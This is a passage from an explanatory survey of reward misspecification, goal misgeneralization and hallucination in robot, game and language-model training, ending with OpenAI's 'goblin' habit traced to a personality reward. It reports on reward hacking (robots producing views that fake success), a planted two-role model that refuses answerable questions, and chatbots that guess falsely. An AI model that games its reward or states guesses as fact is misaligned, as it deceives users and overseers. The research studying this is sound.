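In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for robots. They trained robots on 40 tasks, such as opening a drawer, using only rewards from a model that estimated the robot's progress from video. For each task, they plotted "perceived success", the model's highest progress estimate, against true success. They call high perceived success with low true success reward hacking, meaning that the robot earned reward without doing the task, so in the terms used here the reward was wrong.

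This was the usual failure when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro supplied the reward. They sometimes mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for one holding it, and the robots learned to produce such views. With GPT-5's rewards, robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 7 tasks, compared with 24 using rewards from SOLE-R1, a model Schroeder and colleagues trained for this purpose. The researchers reviewed 100 attempts across all the models and attributed 42% of GPT-5's errors and 9% of SOLE-R1's to seeing a success that hadn't happened. These percentages are rough because the sample was small.

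Most of SOLE-R1's failures had low scores on both measures. The reward was too flat or noisy for the robot to learn the skill. A low score on the training reward therefore points to goal misgeneralization only if the agent scored well in training and still shows the skill.

An experiment by Schroeder and colleagues also shows how a coverage gap can cause a wrong reward. The training videos for SOLE-R1, the model that gave the robot its reward, included failed and clumsy attempts. When they trained a version almost entirely on expert attempts, reward hacking increased substantially, because the model gave too much reward for positions that only looked close to success. The robot's behaviour got worse because of cases missing from the reward model's training data, so giving the robot more practice would not address the cause.

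### Missing levels and a misleading cue

In CoinRun, the end of the level was a spurious cue because it marked the coin's position in training but not in the test. The training data also had a coverage gap because no level had a coin anywhere else. These two descriptions refer to the same fact, which is the point of the objection that every spurious correlation is a gap in coverage. But only some kinds of extra data would have helped. The 100,000 training levels already varied widely in their obstacles and enemies, which taught the agent to play well in new levels, but the coin was always at the end.

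Extra data helped when it broke the link between the object and its usual location. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level during training was enough for the agent to find them throughout the level. Langosco and colleagues needed more variation in a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. They first trained with the cheese always in the top right corner, then let it appear in a gradually larger area around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a cue until the area was quite large.

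In other experiments, the training data included situations that contradicted the cue, but too few of them. Shah and colleagues trained one agent to play a game in which it earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned no points. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test games of 200 steps, the agent still spent time collecting shields instead of apples after its shields had destroyed all the monsters. An agent trained in games of 100 steps, which had spent more time without monsters, did not do this.

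Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a few such situations may not be enough. They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels have the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels, or 0.01 on average across all levels. If training can stop at any agent whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can stop at this one. In general, training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than the allowed shortfall in average reward.

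They varied the share of distinguishing levels in three maze games. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short. They measure this by regret, the difference between the best possible reward V in a level θ and the reward that the agent's rule of behaviour, π, obtains there:

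regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π′ ranges over all possible rules. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when it is elsewhere. A second program searches for levels with high regret and presents them more often, so they are no longer rare in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of levels.

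In practice, the result depends on how well the program can find these levels and estimate regret. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best one worked in every game at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. But it calculated the best possible reward by solving each maze exactly, which is rarely possible outside such games. When it had to estimate that reward from the agent's experience, it did worse than ordinary training in one game. The method also needs a reward function that remains correct in rare levels, so it would not have helped in CoastRunners.

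An earlier paper, *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), describes an agent that solves the moved-coin problem without any further reward information from the new levels.

### What the agent learned instead

Showing that an agent learned the wrong goal is easier than identifying the goal it learned. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic's estimates guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference.

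The researchers then made the wall at the end permeable. If the agent's goal was to reach the wall, it should have stopped there. Instead, it kept going right through the wall all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's behaviour fits the goal "move right", whereas the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall". Either goal would have led the agent to the coin in training.

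Names for learned goals can also be misleading when an agent chooses between objects. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined an apparent preference for shape and traced it to the colour channel the agent happened to use to detect its target. It also warns that training runs that differ only in random seed may produce different goals.

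Such choices may still be predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history reveals what it will pursue in new settings. They trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, most of them first one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a score, so that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. In 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

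Shape affected preferences more than colour did in these mazes. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. An engineer looking for the cause of an unwanted goal may therefore need to examine earlier training as well as the latest reward. Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from the sequence of training targets, though so far only for simple mazes.

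Engineers can sometimes read the learned rule directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose behaviour is a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about what is in front of the agent. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved this layout, but its tree showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. A retrained agent solved layouts with the goal and lava in random places. This kind of inspection can reveal a problem before the agent fails in use, but large neural networks are much harder to read than a small tree.

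### Was it the wrong lesson?

Throughout training, reaching the end of a CoinRun level earned an agent exactly the same reward as reaching the coin. Critics therefore ask in what sense "go to the end" was the wrong lesson. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares objects that the term "misgeneralization" implies an agent had the intended concept and extended it badly. Evolution selected primates for leaving descendants, but primates that invent condoms are not misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, because they never pursued that concept.

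Some commenters on the essay defend the term. One argues that "mis" expresses the programmer's view, as when a programmer says that software did the wrong thing. Another says that the goal an observer would use to describe the behaviour is what generalizes, both in CoinRun and in a husky classifier that responds to snow. A third suggests "malgeneralization" for a result that is unwelcome but not incorrect.

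The choice of word doesn't affect the test, because the reward function still scores the two behaviours differently once the coin moves. It matters more when it is unclear how the reward applies to new situations. In the same discussion, one of the CoinRun researchers conceded that extending a reward function beyond its training situations is questionable. This causes no trouble in CoinRun, where the code rewards touching a coin anywhere, but a reward for "making people happy" is harder to extend. If an AI trained on that reward drugged everyone, this researcher would blame the reward, because the AI would still score well. That assumes drugged people count as happy under the reward.

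### The same pattern in language models

Researchers have begun to reproduce goal misgeneralization in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every multiple-choice training question was option A. The labels were right, but the models learned to choose by position. Further training without this pattern reversed the change, though unevenly. This resembles CoinRun, where the agent learned to go to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

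In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a case in which lost ability can't explain the failure. They taught a small language model two roles. As "Alice", it answered questions marked "Distribution: A" and refused those marked B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. After this training, it adopted each role about half the time. The researchers then trained it only on questions marked A, rewarding correct answers.

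The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions marked A and fell from 40% to zero on questions marked B. The questions were identical apart from the mark, so the model had the knowledge to answer both. The reward was also correct and would have given every refusal a zero. Models usually do badly on missing cases because they have learned too little about them, but here training on one kind of case made the model worse at the other.

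Another version used years as the marks. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not fix its behaviour on 2027 tasks. A few randomly placed coins had changed the CoinRun agent's behaviour throughout the game, but here each addition fixed only the year it covered. Barzdukas and colleagues planted this behaviour on purpose, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs in deployed models.

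## Chatbots that state false facts

The language model that Barzdukas and colleagues trained refused questions it could have answered. Chatbots more often have the opposite fault and give false answers instead of declining. Researchers call a fluent false statement a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

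Researchers have proposed all three causes to explain why chatbots state false facts. The training text may mention a fact too rarely or not at all, tests and rewards may give models credit for guessing, or a strong association may lead a model to the wrong answer even when it can produce the right one.

### Facts that appear only once in training

To build a chatbot, developers first train a model to predict the text in an enormous collection. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. In post-training, they teach the base model to answer questions helpfully. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on the error rate of base models that applies even if every sentence in the training text is true.

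The limit concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A model can learn a spelling rule from some words and apply it to others, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it work out another person's. To estimate how often a question will be about someone whose birthday the training text leaves out, Kalai and colleagues use a method devised by Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of items that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday statements are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. The limit is

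error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The singleton rate s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. The inequality holds with probability at least 99%.

Suppose the training text has 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then s is 0.2, and m is 364 because all but one of the 365 dates are wrong. The second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so a base model should give a false date for at least 18% of birthday questions, minus δ. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term would be 0.118 and the lower bound about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a training method that would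 keep the error rate in the larger example at about 20%, so the lower bound there is close to what a calibrated model can achieve.

δ is the difference between how often the model produces answers to which it gives a probability above 1/m and how often those answers occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, but if the training text always answered such questions, the model's δ would be 1 and the limit would be below zero. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every chatbot must hallucinate, and post-training often makes models less calibrated.

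Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of mistakes in sorting true statements from false ones. Suppose someone mixes true birthdays with an equal number of random false ones and sorts them using the model's probabilities. For people whose birthdays are absent from the training text, the sorting can do no better than chance, which is a 50% error rate. Nearly every date the model gives for these people is therefore false.

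The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is random, unrelated to the other answers and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text does. Users who asked mostly about celebrities would get fewer wrong birthdays. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier limit in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it didn't cover questions or the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier limit becomes uninformative for very large training sets unless one adds an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are.

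In simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns increased the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, and the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line. This is good evidence that rare facts can cause hallucinations, because the researchers controlled how often each fact appeared. In some cases they also halved the rate by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which made the model less calibrated but added no facts.

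This coverage gap is harder to fill than the one in the pneumonia example. A classifier trained on X-rays of some children can learn to read X-rays of others, but adding one person's birthday to a chatbot's training data corrects only its answers about that person.

Rare facts also can't explain every hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026, discusses invented references to books and articles. Most publications are mentioned in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often made up references. The paper suggests that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles. A similar lack of capacity may explain why DeepSeek-V3, which processes text in chunks of several letters, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The related model DeepSeek-R1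 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

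Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and an error or abstention earns none, guessing earns an average of 0.2 points. If each error instead loses L points, guessing earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8L. For a model with probability p of being right, guessing has a higher average score than abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Points lost for an error | Average score for guessing at 20% confidence | Score for abstaining | Confidence needed to justify a guess |
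|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | Above 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0 | Above 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 0 | Above 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 0 | Above 90% |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains false statements.

Accuracy is a proxy objective because developers want reliable answers, and it counts only the correct ones. The *Nature* paper illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, scored higher on accuracy, answering 20.6% of the questions correctly compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But it answered 76.8% incorrectly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the questions.

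When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that abstaining would earn no points, its share of right answers rose to 21.8% and its share of wrong answers rose to 76.7%, a gain of almost ten wrong answers for every extra right one. Only the stated grading rule had changed, so the model must have been abstaining on questions where it could have guessed. The same instruction hardly affected o4-mini, which was already answering nearly every question. That fits the idea that o4-mini's training rewarded guessing, but doesn't prove it.

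The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four larger models. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention how answers would be graded. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the reported scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

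| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Score if an error costs 1 point, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.07, 0.14 |

The check cut errors by a third to two-thirds, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four models. Stating the grading rule helped even without the check. When the question said that abstaining would earn half credit, equivalent to a one-point penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. They were too confident in wrong answers, which a new grading rule can't fix by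 itself.

Experiments that change the reward in training provide more direct evidence than these tests, which left training unchanged. *TruthRL* (2025) found that a reward that treated wrong answers and abstentions alike quickly drove abstention to nearly zero. A three-level reward, which scored abstentions between right and wrong answers, preserved some abstention. *KARL* (2026) also reports that a right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy but eliminated abstention and led to many hallucinations.

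A three-level reward can fail too. *KARL* found that training could collapse until the model always abstained. The training method compares several responses to the same question, and if they all abstain, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of failure mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

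*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full reward for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. After this training, Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model that had rarely abstained, did so on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of general facts, and 27.5% in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It still answered many questions, although it could have earned a perfect score by always abstaining. According to the paper, keeping its confident answers was the easiest way to earn more reward without changing its behaviour much. These rewards can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of something false, but they don't teach it the missing fact.

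### Ignorance or error despite knowledge

A model may also give a wrong answer because it fails to use something it has learned, as BERT did with its knowledge of grammar. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, looked for such errors in three small open models. They asked each model every trivia question six times. They counted the model as knowing a fact if all six answers were right and as ignorant of it if all six were wrong, and left out the cases in between.

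They then asked the known questions again with different text in front of each. Some of the text was harmless, such as a request for factual and precise answers. Other versions contained typing errors and a story about students who only needed to pass a test, or wrong answers to three other questions. The models now got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after a request for factual answers.

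Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions and only 1% to 3% of those on unknown ones. Simhi and colleagues conclude that prompting can help only when the model has the knowledge. That is plausible, but the way they sorted the questions explains part of the difference, because a model that has answered a question correctly six times is likely to do so again after almost any change of wording. In the mildest condition, the prompt that produced the errors already asked for factual and precise answers. Adding another such request corrected 17% to 34% of those errors, so the change of wording may have mattered more than the instruction.

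A follow-up, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), found that models can make these errors with high certainty. Penalizing errors would not prevent the high-certainty ones, because the model's confidence would already be above the threshold for answering.

Larger models seem to store most well-documented facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two of these reversed the fact, so they might ask where the band Oasis played its first show and then which band played its first show at that club. The model had to answer each question correctly in more than half of its gradable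 attempts.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the first group and 84.6% from the second. When models built to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

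Calderon and colleagues therefore blame poor recall instead of missing knowledge. But a coverage gap can still cause poor recall. A model that has read a fact in only one kind of sentence may be able to complete that sentence but not answer a question about the fact. Stating the fact in more ways during training might help, and Calderon and colleagues suggest adding generated questions and answers. Their result doesn't contradict the singleton limit, because facts on Wikipedia are more prominent than a birthday that appears only in one obituary.

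How many of a chatbot's false statements come from missing knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count a fact as accessible if the model gets it right even once under any rewording, instruction or sampling setting. They call a confident error a "semantic illusion" if the fact is accessible and a "confabulation" if it isn't. They tested fourteen existing methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models, and the methods were far better at correcting semantic illusions than confabulations. Trying more rewordings can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit on the share of confident errors that involve inaccessible facts.

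A single correct answer could also be luck. If a model guesses among five equally likely answers, its chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. In the study, models typically answered fewer than one in five of 30 rewordings correctly for questions in the semantic-illusion group, so some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. A model is much less likely to pass the six-out-of-six rule that Simhi and colleagues used by luck, but the rule leaves out facts that a model knows imperfectly.

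### When an association overrides a decisive fact

These experiments show that models sometimes fail to use what they know, but they don't explain why. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose that a common association in the training text can outweigh the fact that should decide the answer. For example, a model asked which physicist did not formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, may answer "Einstein" because it has so often seen his name next to the theory. The model would then be relying on a spurious correlation.

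In their theory, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one are at least roughly

(f_wrong / f_right) × (q_wrong / q_right)

where f is how often each association appears in pretraining and q is the probability that it produces its own answer. If the misleading association is nine times as common and the two are equally reliable, the model is about nine times as likely to give the wrong answer. The decisive fact doesn't appear in this formula because the theorem assumes that the rest of the question doesn't change the relative weight of the two associations. The conclusion that frequency decides the answer follows almost directly from that assumption, so the theory needs support from experiments.

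Hu and colleagues built TrapQA, a test with 2,925 questions about scientists and 500 about everyday situations. For each scientist question, they chose two people with similar careers and had Gemini write a description that broadly fitted both, plus a fact that ruled out one. The models received the description and the two names and had to pick the right person without searching the web.

Each question also came with two probes about the decisive fact alone. One was about whether the fact ruled out the wrong scientist, and the other was about whether it was compatible with the right one. If a model answers both probes correctly but picks the wrong scientist, missing knowledge of those facts is unlikely to be the reason.

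| Model and setting | Errors on all questions | Errors when both probes were right | Errors when at least one probe was wrong | Share of all errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 18.99% | 39.74% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 2.62% | 28.86% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 34.46% | 41.30% | 55.10% |
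| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 6.04% | 27.89% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 2.01% | 19.05% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 2.59% | 27.27% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 7.91% | 34.52% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 6.25% | 37.20% | 53.00% |

Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, though Gemini's low rates may partly reflect its role in writing the questions. In six of the eight settings, the model had answered both probes correctly for most of the questions it got wrong. Hu and colleagues add that the model got both probes wrong in at most 5.50% of its errors, but this understates the role of ignorance, because a single false belief about either scientist could be enough to mislead it. The error rate was much higher in every setting when the model missed at least one probe.

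Giving the models full profiles of both scientists reduced the error rate to zero in six settings and to no more than 3.38% in the others. This shows that the models could compare the two people once they had the facts. But profiles would also help a model that had never learned the facts, so only the probes can separate ignorance from a failure to use knowledge.

### What the probes leave open

A correct answer to a probe shows that a model can produce the fact when asked directly, but not that a common association caused the error on the longer question. The model might have failed to recall the fact while reading the description, or given it too little weight among the other details. Hu and colleagues say they did not measure how often the associations appear in the pretraining text, because the companies don't disclose it. They also say that frequency may not be the only cause.

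Hu and colleagues tested one simple version of the theory, in which models prefer the more famous scientist. They measured fame by the views, length and external links of each person's Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.30% of questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, got 8.20% of them wrong, compared with 13.52% of the others. Hu and colleagues infer that the misleading associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and an award. That may be right, but they proposed it after the simpler prediction failed and did not test it separately.

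Researchers could get stronger evidence by removing the suspected misleading detail from the description and testing the chatbot again. They could also use an open model with public training text and count how often each association occurs in that text.

The everyday questions contain the decisive information, so the model doesn't have to recall it. On the 500 questions, Claude made 81 errors (16.2%), GPT 44 (8.8%), Gemini 18 (3.6%) and DeepSeek 182 (36.4%). These errors are bad choices rather than false statements, but they show that models can also go wrong when no fact is missing. In a similar example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. Changing the distance to five kilometres would test whether the short distance caused the error.

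### How the causes combine

Several causes can contribute to the same false statement. Suppose someone asks a chatbot where a little-known Danish physicist studied. The answer is Aarhus, but the training text mentions this only once, and because of this coverage gap the chatbot can't recall it. Most of the Danish physicists in its training text studied in Copenhagen, and this association makes "Copenhagen" its best guess, with a 20% chance of being right. If training rewarded right answers and did not penalise wrong ones, the chatbot will probably guess "Copenhagen" rather than say it doesn't know.

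Each repair would have a different effect. More training text about this physicist could lead the chatbot to answer "Aarhus". Penalizing wrong answers could lead it to say "I don't know". Weakening the link between Danish physicists and Copenhagen might only lead it to name another wrong city.

The same penalty may do little when a model can recall the fact but confidently follows an association instead. Checking whether repeated answers agree may not help much either. Hu and colleagues used semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, to try to detect a small Llama model's errors on the scientist questions. Its AUC was 0.528, barely better than chance. A consistency check can catch an unstable guess, as it did on SimpleQA, but it will miss an error that the model repeats every time.

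## The reward that made ChatGPT mention goblins

Kalai and colleagues could tell which answers the benchmarks rewarded because the scoring rules were public. A developer that rewards something by accident has to work backwards from the odd behaviour through its own training records. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this after its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful style.

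### Narrowing down the cause

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. It included creatures in the search because a safety researcher had noticed a few. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This before-and-after comparison couldn't show whether the model or its users had changed, and OpenAI didn't find the numbers alarming. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*.

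OpenAI then looked at which personality the user had selected. The "Nerdy" option instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. If the models had picked up an internet trend, goblins should have appeared more evenly across personalities. But the figures don't rule out that the instructions alone produced the goblins, or that people who choose a nerdy chatbot talk more about fantasy games.

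Next, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by them should do so in about half. Because the task was the same, its subject can't explain the difference. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited or how large the differences were. The higher scores may have been due to wittier writing around the words instead of the words themselves. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same output and scoring it again.

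The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it didn't directly explain the goblins elsewhere. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 50 per thousand outputs with the instructions, they would rise from about 0.1 to 0.5 without them. Since the habit also grew without the instructions, they can't be the whole cause. OpenAI concluded that the style had transferred from one setting to the other. But a second cause that acted on both settings, such as a different reward, would also have produced proportional rises.

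### How the habit spread

Reusing a model's outputs as training data could have spread the habit. Playful answers earn a higher reward, and some of them mention goblins, so the model learns to mention goblins more often. Developers then use some of its outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The next model can pick up the habit from these examples even if nobody rewards it again. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared unusually often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

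This explanation fits all the comparisons, but OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained the same model with only the Nerdy reward removed. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, removed the reward from training and filtered out training data with creature words. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the personality was retired. This drop confirms that many of them came from the personality, but it doesn't test the reward's effect, because retiring the personality changed the instructions without changing the trained model. The health-risk researchers had stronger evidence because they retrained their model and changed only the label.

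GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so it could have learned the habit from the reward, from the recycled creature examples or from both. Something OpenAI missed could also have caused the increase. Training one copy without the reward and another without those examples would show how much each contributed. OpenAI instead added an instruction to Codex that suppressed the goblin mentions without removing their cause.

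OpenAI also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. If it started before the reward was introduced, the reward amplified it. OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward came to favour creatures.

### One fault with two descriptions

The scorer behind the Nerdy reward was supposed to recognise a playful, nerdy style. Creature metaphors probably accompanied that style often enough to be a useful cue, and the scorer gave credit for them even where they added nothing. This spurious correlation in the scorer became a proxy objective for the chatbot trained on its scores, because mentioning goblins earned more reward. Like the boat-racing agent, the chatbot did well on its training reward, so the fault was in the reward.

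Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different repairs. Developers could correct the scorer by showing it playful answers without creatures and dull answers with them. Giving the chatbot more practice with the same scorer would strengthen the habit. Neither description fully explains the goblins that appeared without the Nerdy instructions, since the Nerdy reward did not apply there. Their appearance looks more like a habit spreading beyond the setting where the model learned it.

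OpenAI doesn't say how it built the scorer. If it was a language model following written criteria, the criteria themselves may have asked for whimsy, and the objective would have been wrong from the start. More often, the scorer is a reward model trained on human choices. People compare two answers, A and B, and the reward model learns scores r that predict which one they prefer, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

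P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to an answer's score for mentioning a goblin. It then predicts that people will prefer the goblin answer to an equally good one 62% of the time, which looks like a minor flaw. Training can make it a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of training that raises reward while keeping the model close to its starting point:

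P_after(answer) ∝ P_before(answer) × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favors answers with higher reward. If goblin answers are otherwise no better or worse than the rest, training multiplies their odds by e^(0.5β). When β is 10, their odds rise by a factor of 148, so if goblins appeared in one answer in a thousand before training, they would appear in about 13% of answers afterward.

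### Reward models that favour length and formatting

Goblins are an unusual cue, but reward models commonly favour other surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several of these features by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between an answer's length and its score in three reward models, two of which were trained with methods designed to remove length bias.

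Longer answers are sometimes better, so a correlation between reward and length doesn't prove that a reward model uses a shortcut. The RM-Bench test provides better evidence because it varies the style of right and wrong answers. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models do little better than chance on its Hard setting, where style doesn't help.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) summarises an analysis of two ways preference data can teach a model to use a cue. The cue may be more common in the answers people chose than in those they rejected. Or it may be equally common in both overall but tend to accompany real quality, so that the model learns to treat the cue as part of that quality. Putting as many goblins in the rejected answers as in the chosen ones would therefore not always stop a model from learning to favour them.

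Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, apply an intervention test to reward models during training. They rewrite each chosen answer using fixed rules that remove headings and bold text, cut repetition or neutralise the tone, and leave the prompt and the rejected answer unchanged. They then compare the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, m, with its lead after the rewrite, m′. The sensitivity score s for a pair is

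s = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of rewrites with m′ < 0)

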